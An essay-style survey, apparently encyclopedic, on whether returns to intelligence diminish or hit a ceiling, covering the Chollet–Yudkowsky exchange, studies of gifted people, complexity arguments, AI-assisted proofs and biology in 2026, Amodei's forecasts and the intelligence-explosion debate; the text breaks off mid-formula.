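# Are there diminishing returns or a ceiling on how useful intelligence can be?

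## What is in dispute, and what the differences between minds show

Returns to intelligence are the gains in what a mind gets done when its intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. Intelligence here means the general ability to solve problems by learning, reasoning and planning, as distinct from resources such as data, laboratories, money, computing power and time. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how large the returns are, and much of what they expect from a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, depends on their view.

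People often confuse whether intelligence has a ceiling with how much an increase in intelligence achieves in the world. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A mind could grow more intelligent without limit and still have to wait ten years for someone to build the telescope it needs. Intelligence could also reach its limit a little above the best humans, and that small advantage could still change a great deal.

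Diminishing returns, a separate idea, mean that each further unit of an input adds less than the one before, but the total can keep growing. For example, a quantity that grows with the logarithm of its input gains the same amount every time the input doubles, so each such gain takes more input than the last, though the gains never end. When returns fall off sharply, the likely cause is usually a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits the result however plentiful the other inputs are.

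The modern argument begins with the British statistician I. J. Good. He pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual tasks could design better machines than humans can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and human intelligence falls far behind.

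Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who expect high returns hold that a mind far more intelligent than any human would soon outmatch humanity in science and strategy. Others, including François Chollet and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, stress bottlenecks and hold that extra intelligence achieves little without experiments, resources and time. The two camps disagree partly about what counts as intelligence. If a mind thinks a thousand times faster than a human or runs in a million copies, the high-returns camp tends to count the extra speed or copies as intelligence, while the bottleneck camp tends to count them as a resource.

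### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed only to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not present the full case for an explosion.

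The most abstract of those arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no problem-solving algorithm does better than random guessing when its performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each given equal weight. Chollet concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for some set of problems, such as those involved in being an octopus or a human.

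Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it is relevant to the real world. Weighting all problems equally means weighting all possible worlds equally, including the vast majority in which the past has no bearing on the future. Our world is orderly, so a method that exploits order can do well in an enormous range of situations without built-in knowledge specific to any of them.

A coin of unknown bias makes the point in numbers. Suppose that the coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability of heads on the next flip, after *M* heads and *N* tails, as

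$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 0.67, which is close to the observed frequency even though the rule started with no knowledge of the coin. A different predictor treats every possible sequence of flips as equally likely, as "no free lunch" assumes. After a thousand heads in a row, it still gives another head a probability of 1/2, because under that assumption a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads.

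Yudkowsky uses the coin to rank prediction methods by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias, but it misses patterns. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a human notices the cycle and predicts each flip. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable pattern and favours simpler ones, is more general still. No real machine can run it, but it provides a standard for what it means to call one mind more general than another.

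The theorem therefore fails as an objection. But the coin example also shows a limit on intelligence, which Yudkowsky does not point out. If the true chance of heads is 0.73 and the flips are independent, the best possible predictor calls 73 per cent of them correctly, and more intelligence cannot raise that figure. Laplace's rule comes very close to it within a couple of hundred flips. A perfectly informed mind beats a simple learner by a wide margin only at the start, or where there is a pattern that the simple learner cannot see. The value of more intelligence therefore depends on how much undiscovered pattern a problem contains, which will differ between fields.

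Chollet also argues that if the brain alone determined what someone could do, people of extremely high IQ would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world, but they don't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. The MIRI piece's stronger reply is that humans are a very narrow sample of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it can't have contained much machinery that other brains lack, because complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. If an ability needed ten separate parts and half the population carried the gene for each, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. What varies between people is therefore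 mostly minor.

The variation among humans does not necessarily show the limits of minds in general. Yudkowsky offers two counterexamples. The first is that no chimpanzee, however gifted, has come near to building a rocket, so someone who judged the limits of primates by the cleverest chimpanzee would have concluded that nobody could walk on the Moon. The second is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within three days it played far better than any human, and no human genius could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone.

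Both examples show that the human maximum is not a general maximum, but neither isolates what intelligence adds when other things stay fixed. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in having language and a culture that accumulates over generations. The human brain was clearly necessary, since a chimpanzee raised among books still does not become an engineer, but people with much the same brain took most of our species' history to get from stone tools to rockets. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in its three days. It could gain that much experience easily because Go has exact rules, a computer can play it quickly, and every game ends with an unambiguous result.

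Yudkowsky also infers from the fossil record that each addition to the hominid brain was worth more than the last, because brains kept growing over the last few million years even though they use a lot of energy. If that is right, returns were rising on the way to the human level. But those returns were in surviving offspring, which is weak evidence about returns in physics.

Chollet's third argument is that the bottleneck lies outside the individual brain. A clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and a potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little to learn. Most of what we call human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions, so Chollet expects civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, to produce better AI, at the same steady pace as it has produced everything else. The philosopher Magnus Vinding similarly argues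 in *Reflections on Intelligence* that human power comes far more from accumulated tools and cooperation than from individual brains.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that a mind's need for some experience, tools and help from others does not show that it needs a lot of them, or that getting them takes decades. Civilisation put a great deal of collective effort into Go, and one program overtook all of it. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show that human brains combine badly when they can only talk to one another. It does show that for chess, but a chess move is hard to divide among many people. The work of designing an aircraft or running a clinical trial can be divided fairly well, so a crowd may be much harder to beat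 at those tasks.

Chollet claims that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate for decades despite more researchers and better tools. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history and blames human bureaucracy, but offers no evidence for that explanation. If progress has instead been held back because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, a superintelligence would face the same difficulty.

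Yudkowsky's reply successfully refutes Chollet's arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Each of those arguments, if sound, would also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, or that no program could overtake the accumulated human knowledge of a game. But Yudkowsky does not estimate how much difference greater intelligence would make. One can accept every point in the reply and still believe that a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would speed up medicine tenfold, or only by a third.

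### Ability and achievement among humans

Chollet's remark about people of very high IQ is partly testable, since psychologists have followed such people for decades. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides detailed evidence against the popular view that ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. This American project identified gifted children by giving them the SAT, a university entrance test, at or before the age of 13. Had they taken it at 17, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, and the differences in their scores would have disappeared.

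*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 people in the top 1 per cent of ability. The researchers divided them into four equal groups by score and, over 25 years later, compared how many had achieved things that are rare in the general population: a doctorate (under 2 per cent of people), a patent (1 per cent), a refereed scientific or literary publication (under 1 per cent each), or an income in the national top 5 per cent. Even the lowest group far exceeded the normal rates, and the highest group did better still. *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025), a page from RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, says the highest group was 3.56 times more likely than the lowest to earn a doctorate, 3.01 times more likely to hold a patent and 2.31 times more likely to have a top income. These figures appear to be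 odds ratios, which somewhat overstate how much more often the highest group reached each outcome. For example, roughly 13 per cent of the highest group held a patent, against 5 per cent of the lowest.

These data show no threshold, but they also show no sign of anyone gaining extraordinary power. Lubinski and Benbow describe 320 participants from the same project who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 per cent earned a doctorate, 15 per cent a patent, and 7.5 per cent tenure at a research-intensive university. These are very successful careers of ordinary kinds, which is roughly what Chollet described.

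One objection is that the children's later achievements may partly reflect their schooling after the test. A reader's comment under Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays a complaint by the writer Erik Hoel that 95 per cent of the participants in one of the project's studies had some form of accelerated schooling. This could well have raised the overall level of achievement, but it explains less of the gap between the highest and lowest groups if both received such help. Lubinski and Benbow also cite similar findings after controls for level of education and quality of university.

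Data from Sweden seem at first to point the other way. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the wages of 59,000 men to their scores on a compulsory military test, taken at 18 or 19 (Linköping University, 2023). Average ability rises with pay over most of the range but levels off above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean (a score that about one man in six exceeds). The best-paid 1 per cent score slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, although they earn about twice as much.

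This finding does not show that extra ability stops raising pay, because Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. If luck and family connections decided who got the few very best-paid jobs, average ability among the top earners would be flat even if every extra point of ability still raised a man's expected pay.

The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts born between 1962 and 1974, with earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The Finnish curve of average ability by earnings closely resembles the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, then gets steeper where the Swedish curve flattens. Limiting the sample to the 336,000 men with earnings on record for all 11 years made little difference. Terviö also looked at average earnings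 by ability, and these rose all the way up, fastest at the top. He could not explain the difference between the countries. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found the same steepening among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Even there, the top 1 per cent of earners score on average only one standard deviation above men with median earnings.

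We can't learn much from these studies about minds well outside the human range. An IQ score records a person's place within a human population, so a score of 1,000 can't be calibrated against anyone, and there is no reason to think that a line fitted between 100 and 160 continues. All the people in these studies have brains of about the same size and speed. Many of the outcomes are also competitive. Universities have a fixed number of tenured posts, only one in twenty people can be in the top 5 per cent by income, and a patent goes to whoever files first. A more able person does better on these measures partly by taking places from other people. If everyone became more able overnight, the number of tenured posts would stay the same, and we can't tell from these studies how much more knowledge the world would have.

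### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

Some writers reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which a superintelligence would rank far above humans. In his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kevin Kelly describes intelligence as a collection of many abilities, so that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, outdoes us at remembering the locations of thousands of buried nuts. Kelly adds that no known physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence presumably isn't either. Elsewhere he calls the belief that thought alone solves problems "thinkism". The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), also calls it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a boundless scale of power.

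The research on gifted children gives Kelly some support. Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematical, verbal and spatial ability each predict something that the others do not, and that people who later publish literary work have a different ability profile at 13 from people who later hold patents. They also report a general ability at the core of all three. But even if minds have many dimensions, one mind can be ahead on all those that matter for some purpose. Yudkowsky points out that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, a difference that remains whether or not we call it a gap in intelligence.

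The physicist David Deutsch argues for a ceiling on different grounds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that humans are "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks something similar holds for understanding. Humans can come to understand anything that can be explained, so a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, which we can add to with tools. Even if he is right, in practice nearly everything depends on how much time and memory are needed. A computer from 1950 could in principle run today's software, but too slowly to be useful. Deutsch's claim about what humans can eventually understand therefore doesn't settle the dispute over returns, which is about what gets done this decade.

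In March 2026 Chollet made a narrower claim than in the 2017 essay, in posts that the economist Noah Smith reproduces on the blog Noahpinion. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," Chollet wrote, and compared raising it to making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing makes little difference. On this account, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into usable understanding, and nothing can get more out of its data than the data contain. Chollet grants that clever individuals are not quite at the bound and that machines will have better speed, memory and recall, but thinks people can already get most of those benefits from external tools.

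If intelligence is defined as a ratio, it follows almost directly that it has a bound. How close humans are to that bound is a factual question, and the posts contain no measurements of it. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer and blogger Towell objects that intelligence can only be optimal relative to some set of problems, and that evolution shaped ours for the problems our ancestors met. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store five hundred, but it doesn't let anyone consider them all together, so people miss a pattern that exists only across the whole set. Smith, who takes Chollet's conjecture seriously, similarly suggests on Noahpinion that parts of nature may follow regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp but that a machine could still find.

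Another difficulty with Chollet's ball analogy is that small improvements can multiply. If a task has a hundred steps that must all be right, a mind that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task about 37 per cent of the time. A mind that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete it about 90 per cent of the time. The gain per step is under one percentage point, but the second mind completes more than twice as many tasks. So even if humans are very near Chollet's bound, closing the remaining gap could still be worth a lot.

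Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat the question as open in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They describe machine intelligence as a continuum with a theoretical end point, "Universal AI", a formal ideal related to Solomonoff induction. That end point is a ceiling in a sense, but nothing in the theory implies that humans are near it. The researchers do not predict when or how fast AI will advance beyond the human level. Progress will be slow if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much computing as the last, and exponential if ability grows in proportion to computing. They cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating, but think it may equally reach the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. They think even a system far above the human level would not be omnipotent, and they do not promise that it could cure ageing or rearrange matter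 at will.

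## Mathematics and biology: research without and with experiments

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that curing cancer or extending life takes experiments as well as thought, and that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Fast simulations don't remove the wait, since someone still has to test them against real cells. He thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

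Kelly also grants that such an AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He argues against instant results, which leaves open whether research would go twice or fifty times as fast.

The usual reply is that a better mind learns more from each experiment and picks better ones. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible causes of a disease is the right one, and that each experiment takes a month. A researcher who tests the causes one by one will need about 500 months on average. A researcher who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining causes will need about ten, because ten halvings bring 1,000 down to one. Even the best mind would need about ten experiments to search the full list if each gives only a yes-or-no result, but a better mind might start with a shorter list if old data already exclude most of the causes. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly.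 Still, intelligence can save a lot of time without speeding up the biological processes, but it can't reduce the time below some minimum.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics doesn't require physical experiments, so Kelly's objection hardly applies to it. Checking a proof is also fast when mathematicians write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*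 (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents took part and that a Lean check confirmed the result. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), in The Pioneer, reports that OpenAI had set the same model to work on all six open problems a week earlier and, according to its researcher Noam Brown, "didn't expect it to solve any".

In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of which came from a single prompt each. On 26 October it announced a Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that binds quarks together, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. A panel of five experts, chosen by OpenAI and led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, accepted the proof on 9 November but admitted that they did not fully understand it.

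A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a known estimate, and hundreds of theorems assume it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, after four checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written programs then checked the proof's logic.

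*7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, by the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026), lists four problems that remained wholly or partly open at the end of November: P versus NP, the "mass gap" half of Yang–Mills, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. OpenAI has partial results on the last two. Some mathematicians regard the force in the Navier–Stokes proof as a loophole, although the official problem allows it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later announced a proof for a fluid without any force, but had not yet published the computation it depends on.

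Some of this may have come from resources rather than intelligence. The Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens, the chunks of text, somewhat shorter than a word, that a language model produces. A person talking at 150 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need over 5,000 years to say that much. The computer science result in the next subsection, which Claude found in October, took 14 million tokens, or about seven months of talking at that rate. The lower figure may leave out failed attempts. Even allowing generously for those, a modest amount of good thinking sometimes achieved what a generation of specialists had not.

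The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account of months of work in which an expert repeatedly guided Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The argument also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so the thinking behind it did not start from nothing.

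Even in mathematics, a different bottleneck soon appeared: human understanding. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody has yet explained its ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the road from the announcement to rigorous human understanding "arduous". People who only need the hypothesis to be true can use it today, but those who want to apply the proof's ideas to other problems have to wait for an explanation. AI may well speed that up too.

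### The objection from computational complexity

Some critics of high returns to intelligence argue that it faces a mathematical limit even where it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Their standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to set the switches so that every rule holds.

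With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose that the best method takes time proportional to 2ⁿ. A mind with a thousand times more computing power can then handle

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

more switches in the same time, so it goes from 100 switches to 110. A cleverer method with time proportional to 1.3ⁿ improves this to about 26 extra switches, which is still very little for a thousandfold increase. If most important problems are like this, even an enormous advantage in computing gives a superintelligence only a slight advantage in results.

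In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern breaks this argument into steps and rejects most of them. The theorems about hard problems mostly concern methods that must give exact answers on every input, including the hardest. Real problems rarely require this. Finding the shortest round trip through many cities is as hard as 3-SAT in theory, yet people have solved cases with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. An intelligent agent can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots needn't recognise their surroundings. Finally, Gwern denies that a small advantage in solving problems must have small consequences, because a slightly better competitor may win every time and small gains can compound.

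Gwern also mentions that some of the supposed limits rest on unproved conjectures, which might be false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. The paper gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of switches. Claude found the core of the method on 16 October 2026 without human input, and Anthropic had the result formalised in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation, also with a Lean proof, ten days later.

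This has no practical effect so far, though it seems to directly undermine the complexity objection. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method just tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, and no computer could ever store an input larger than that. This supports Gwern's earlier ranking of false conjectures as the least useful way around the limits.

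The proofs of 2026 are better evidence for Gwern's main point. Theorem proving is one of the tasks the objection treats as intractable, and nobody could have found a proof of 17 million lines by trying combinations of steps. Alpöge and Claude could find one because the theorems that interest mathematicians have a lot of structure, which makes them easier than the worst cases, and earlier work had mapped much of that structure. The proofs give less support to Gwern's other points, because an approximate proof is worthless and nobody has measured how much a small edge helps in mathematics. Some problems may also have no structure to exploit, and a superintelligence would still gain only its ten switches on those.

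### AlphaFold and its stock of experiments

Protein folding used to be a favourite example of the complexity objection. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The number of possible shapes is enormous, and computing the right one from physics takes far too long for most proteins. In the scenario that Kelly mocked in 2008, an AI solved protein folding within hours and then ordered proteins by post. Two days later, the proteins assembled themselves into a nanotechnological device.

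The first part has more or less happened, though nobody has built the self-assembling device. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångström for the protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

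AlphaFold learned how protein sequences relate to shapes, rather than searching through the possible shapes. Its training data was roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out one at a time and collected in a public database since 1971. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein.

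AlphaFold learned from past experiments and now replaces some new ones. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, more than 1,000 for every experimentally determined structure the program had to learn from, and many biologists now look up a shape that they would once have spent months determining. But the program could not have learned to do this from the few hundred structures known in the 1980s, and it does worse where data are scarce, for example on proteins with few known relatives or on how a protein moves. Returns to better analysis can evidently be huge once enough data exist. We don't know how many structures a much more intelligent system would have needed, and knowing that would settle the disagreement between Kelly and his critics.

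### Designing a drug and testing it

Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will cure anyone. The covid vaccines show how much longer testing can take than design. Moderna settled on the sequence of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December.

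The clearest case of a drug that AI helped to design is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months instead of the usual several years. In a mid-stage trial published in *Nature Medicine* (Xu et al., 2025), average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups. The programme was by then about six years old, and the drug still needed larger trials.

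If a drug takes roughly five years to design and seven to test, cutting design to 18 months would alone reduce the total from 12 years to eight and a half. Choosing better drugs to test could matter more, since about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if no trial ran faster.

So far AI seems to have improved one part of that choice. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than the industry's average. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had passed, about the usual rate. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because chemists have plenty of data on what makes a molecule safe and stable,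 and far less on what causes most diseases.

Automated laboratories can also reduce the delay, by making experiments faster and more numerous. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for robots to prepare and measure, and had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Kelly said that nobody could hurry a living cell, but the researchers didn't need to, because these reactions take place in extracts from broken cells, which produce protein within hours. A study of what a drug does to a patient over five years can't avoid the wait in this way.

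### Amodei's estimate for biology

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to quantify how useful intelligence can be. Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He proposes to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

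He names five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take their time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even the most powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
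- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He thinks only the last factor is absolute. Given time, AI can find ways around much of the rest. It might develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on live animals, build the instrument that collects the missing data, or help reform the clinical trial system. He therefore expects the other factors to hold AI back severely at first and less over time.

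Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Part of the gain would thus come from the number of copies and their speed, which the bottleneck camp counts as resources. He argues that over half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made perhaps once a year, usually tools such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He guesses that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because most don't depend on one another and researchers could pursue many at once.

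Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are compatible because many projects can run at once even if none of them can be made shorter. If a project needs five rounds of experiments and each takes a year, it lasts five years however clever its designers are. A civilisation with enough laboratories could run a thousand such projects side by side, and all of them would still finish in year five. Clinical trials are also slow experiments, and Amodei thinks this is largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge groups to detect any benefit. The number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

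His tenfold figure rests on three signs that returns to intelligence are high for the major discoveries. One is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. But an early success also brings money, students and equipment, which partly explain the later successes.

He adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. The example is weaker than it looks, because for much of that time scientists lacked data as well as insight. Biologists noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they didn't see that the repeats enclosed pieces of viral genes until around 2005, after they had sequenced many viruses. An experiment confirmed the immune function in 2007, and the editing tool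 came in 2012. His other example, mRNA vaccines, lacked support from the scientific community, which is a human constraint under his own scheme.

Amodei's last sign is that successful projects are often cheap afterthoughts, which points to ingenuity rather than spending. This is true of CRISPR, but the first human genome cost billions of dollars, and cheap projects often depend on expensive databases, as AlphaFold did. We also rarely hear about the cheap projects that failed. Together, the three signs make it likely that biology is short of good ideas as well as good data, but they don't show whether the right multiple is ten or three.

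Others think Amodei is too cautious. He seems to assume that AI will stay only somewhat above the best humans for the whole five to ten years, while continued progress could produce far more capable systems with vastly more computing power. Such systems might simulate much of what researchers now test, or build robots that run experiments many times faster. Nobody has ever applied that much thought to getting around a bottleneck, so it is hard to be confident that there is no way to do it. This is a fair criticism of any firm upper limit, but it does not show how much faster progress would be, and a simulation of the body can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on.

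Ageing is perhaps the hardest test, because showing that a drug slows it would normally take decades. Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment works. Someone would first have to show that changing the marker lengthens lives. If stored blood samples and medical records from past trials already contain the evidence, a better mind could extract it and avoid most of the wait. Otherwise, researchers will have to follow living people for years.

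## AI research and economic growth: what happens when other inputs stay scarce

AI research depends on slow physical experiments more than mathematics does, but less than biology. Nobody can tell whether a new training method works without trying it, but the experiments run on chips rather than in living bodies, and many finish within hours or days. AI research is also unusual because its results can improve the AIs that do it. Some people therefore expect a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make AI advance faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask what would happen if a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher, all worked on improving AI. Experts disagree sharply about the answer.

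### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He concluded that a single project with the right insights could use fairly little data and computing power to build an AI that improves itself and leaves everyone else behind.

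Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares self-improvement to a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, while one who reinvests it gets exponential growth. Humans have improved their technology while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI that redesigns itself reinvests its gains. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall or to become too fast for humans to follow, because only a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns would keep it between the two. One reader objected that the growth rate in the bond equation can take any value. It could be 5 per cent a year or 5 per cent an hour, so the equation alone doesn't show how fast AI would improve.

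Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s tried to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore expected many firms to advance together, copying and buying from one another.

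So far Hanson has been right that no single project has pulled far ahead of the others, and that AI would need an enormous stock of human knowledge. In a comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader agrees with Yudkowsky that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch instead of reusing parts. The same reader credits Hanson because the leading systems imitated human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

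By 2017 Yudkowsky himself allowed for large bottlenecks. In the MIRI reply to Chollet, he imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might advance AI only 50 times faster, partly because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. That would still fit a decade of progress into about ten weeks. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up their work at most fivefold.

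### What limits a million researchers

One reason for losses on this scale is that some tasks may stay with humans. Suppose that AI can do a share *a* of all research tasks, that AI labour is unlimited, and that *L* human researchers do everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that total research capacity, measured in human researchers, then can't exceed

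$$\frac{L}{(1-a)^{1/(1-s)}}$$

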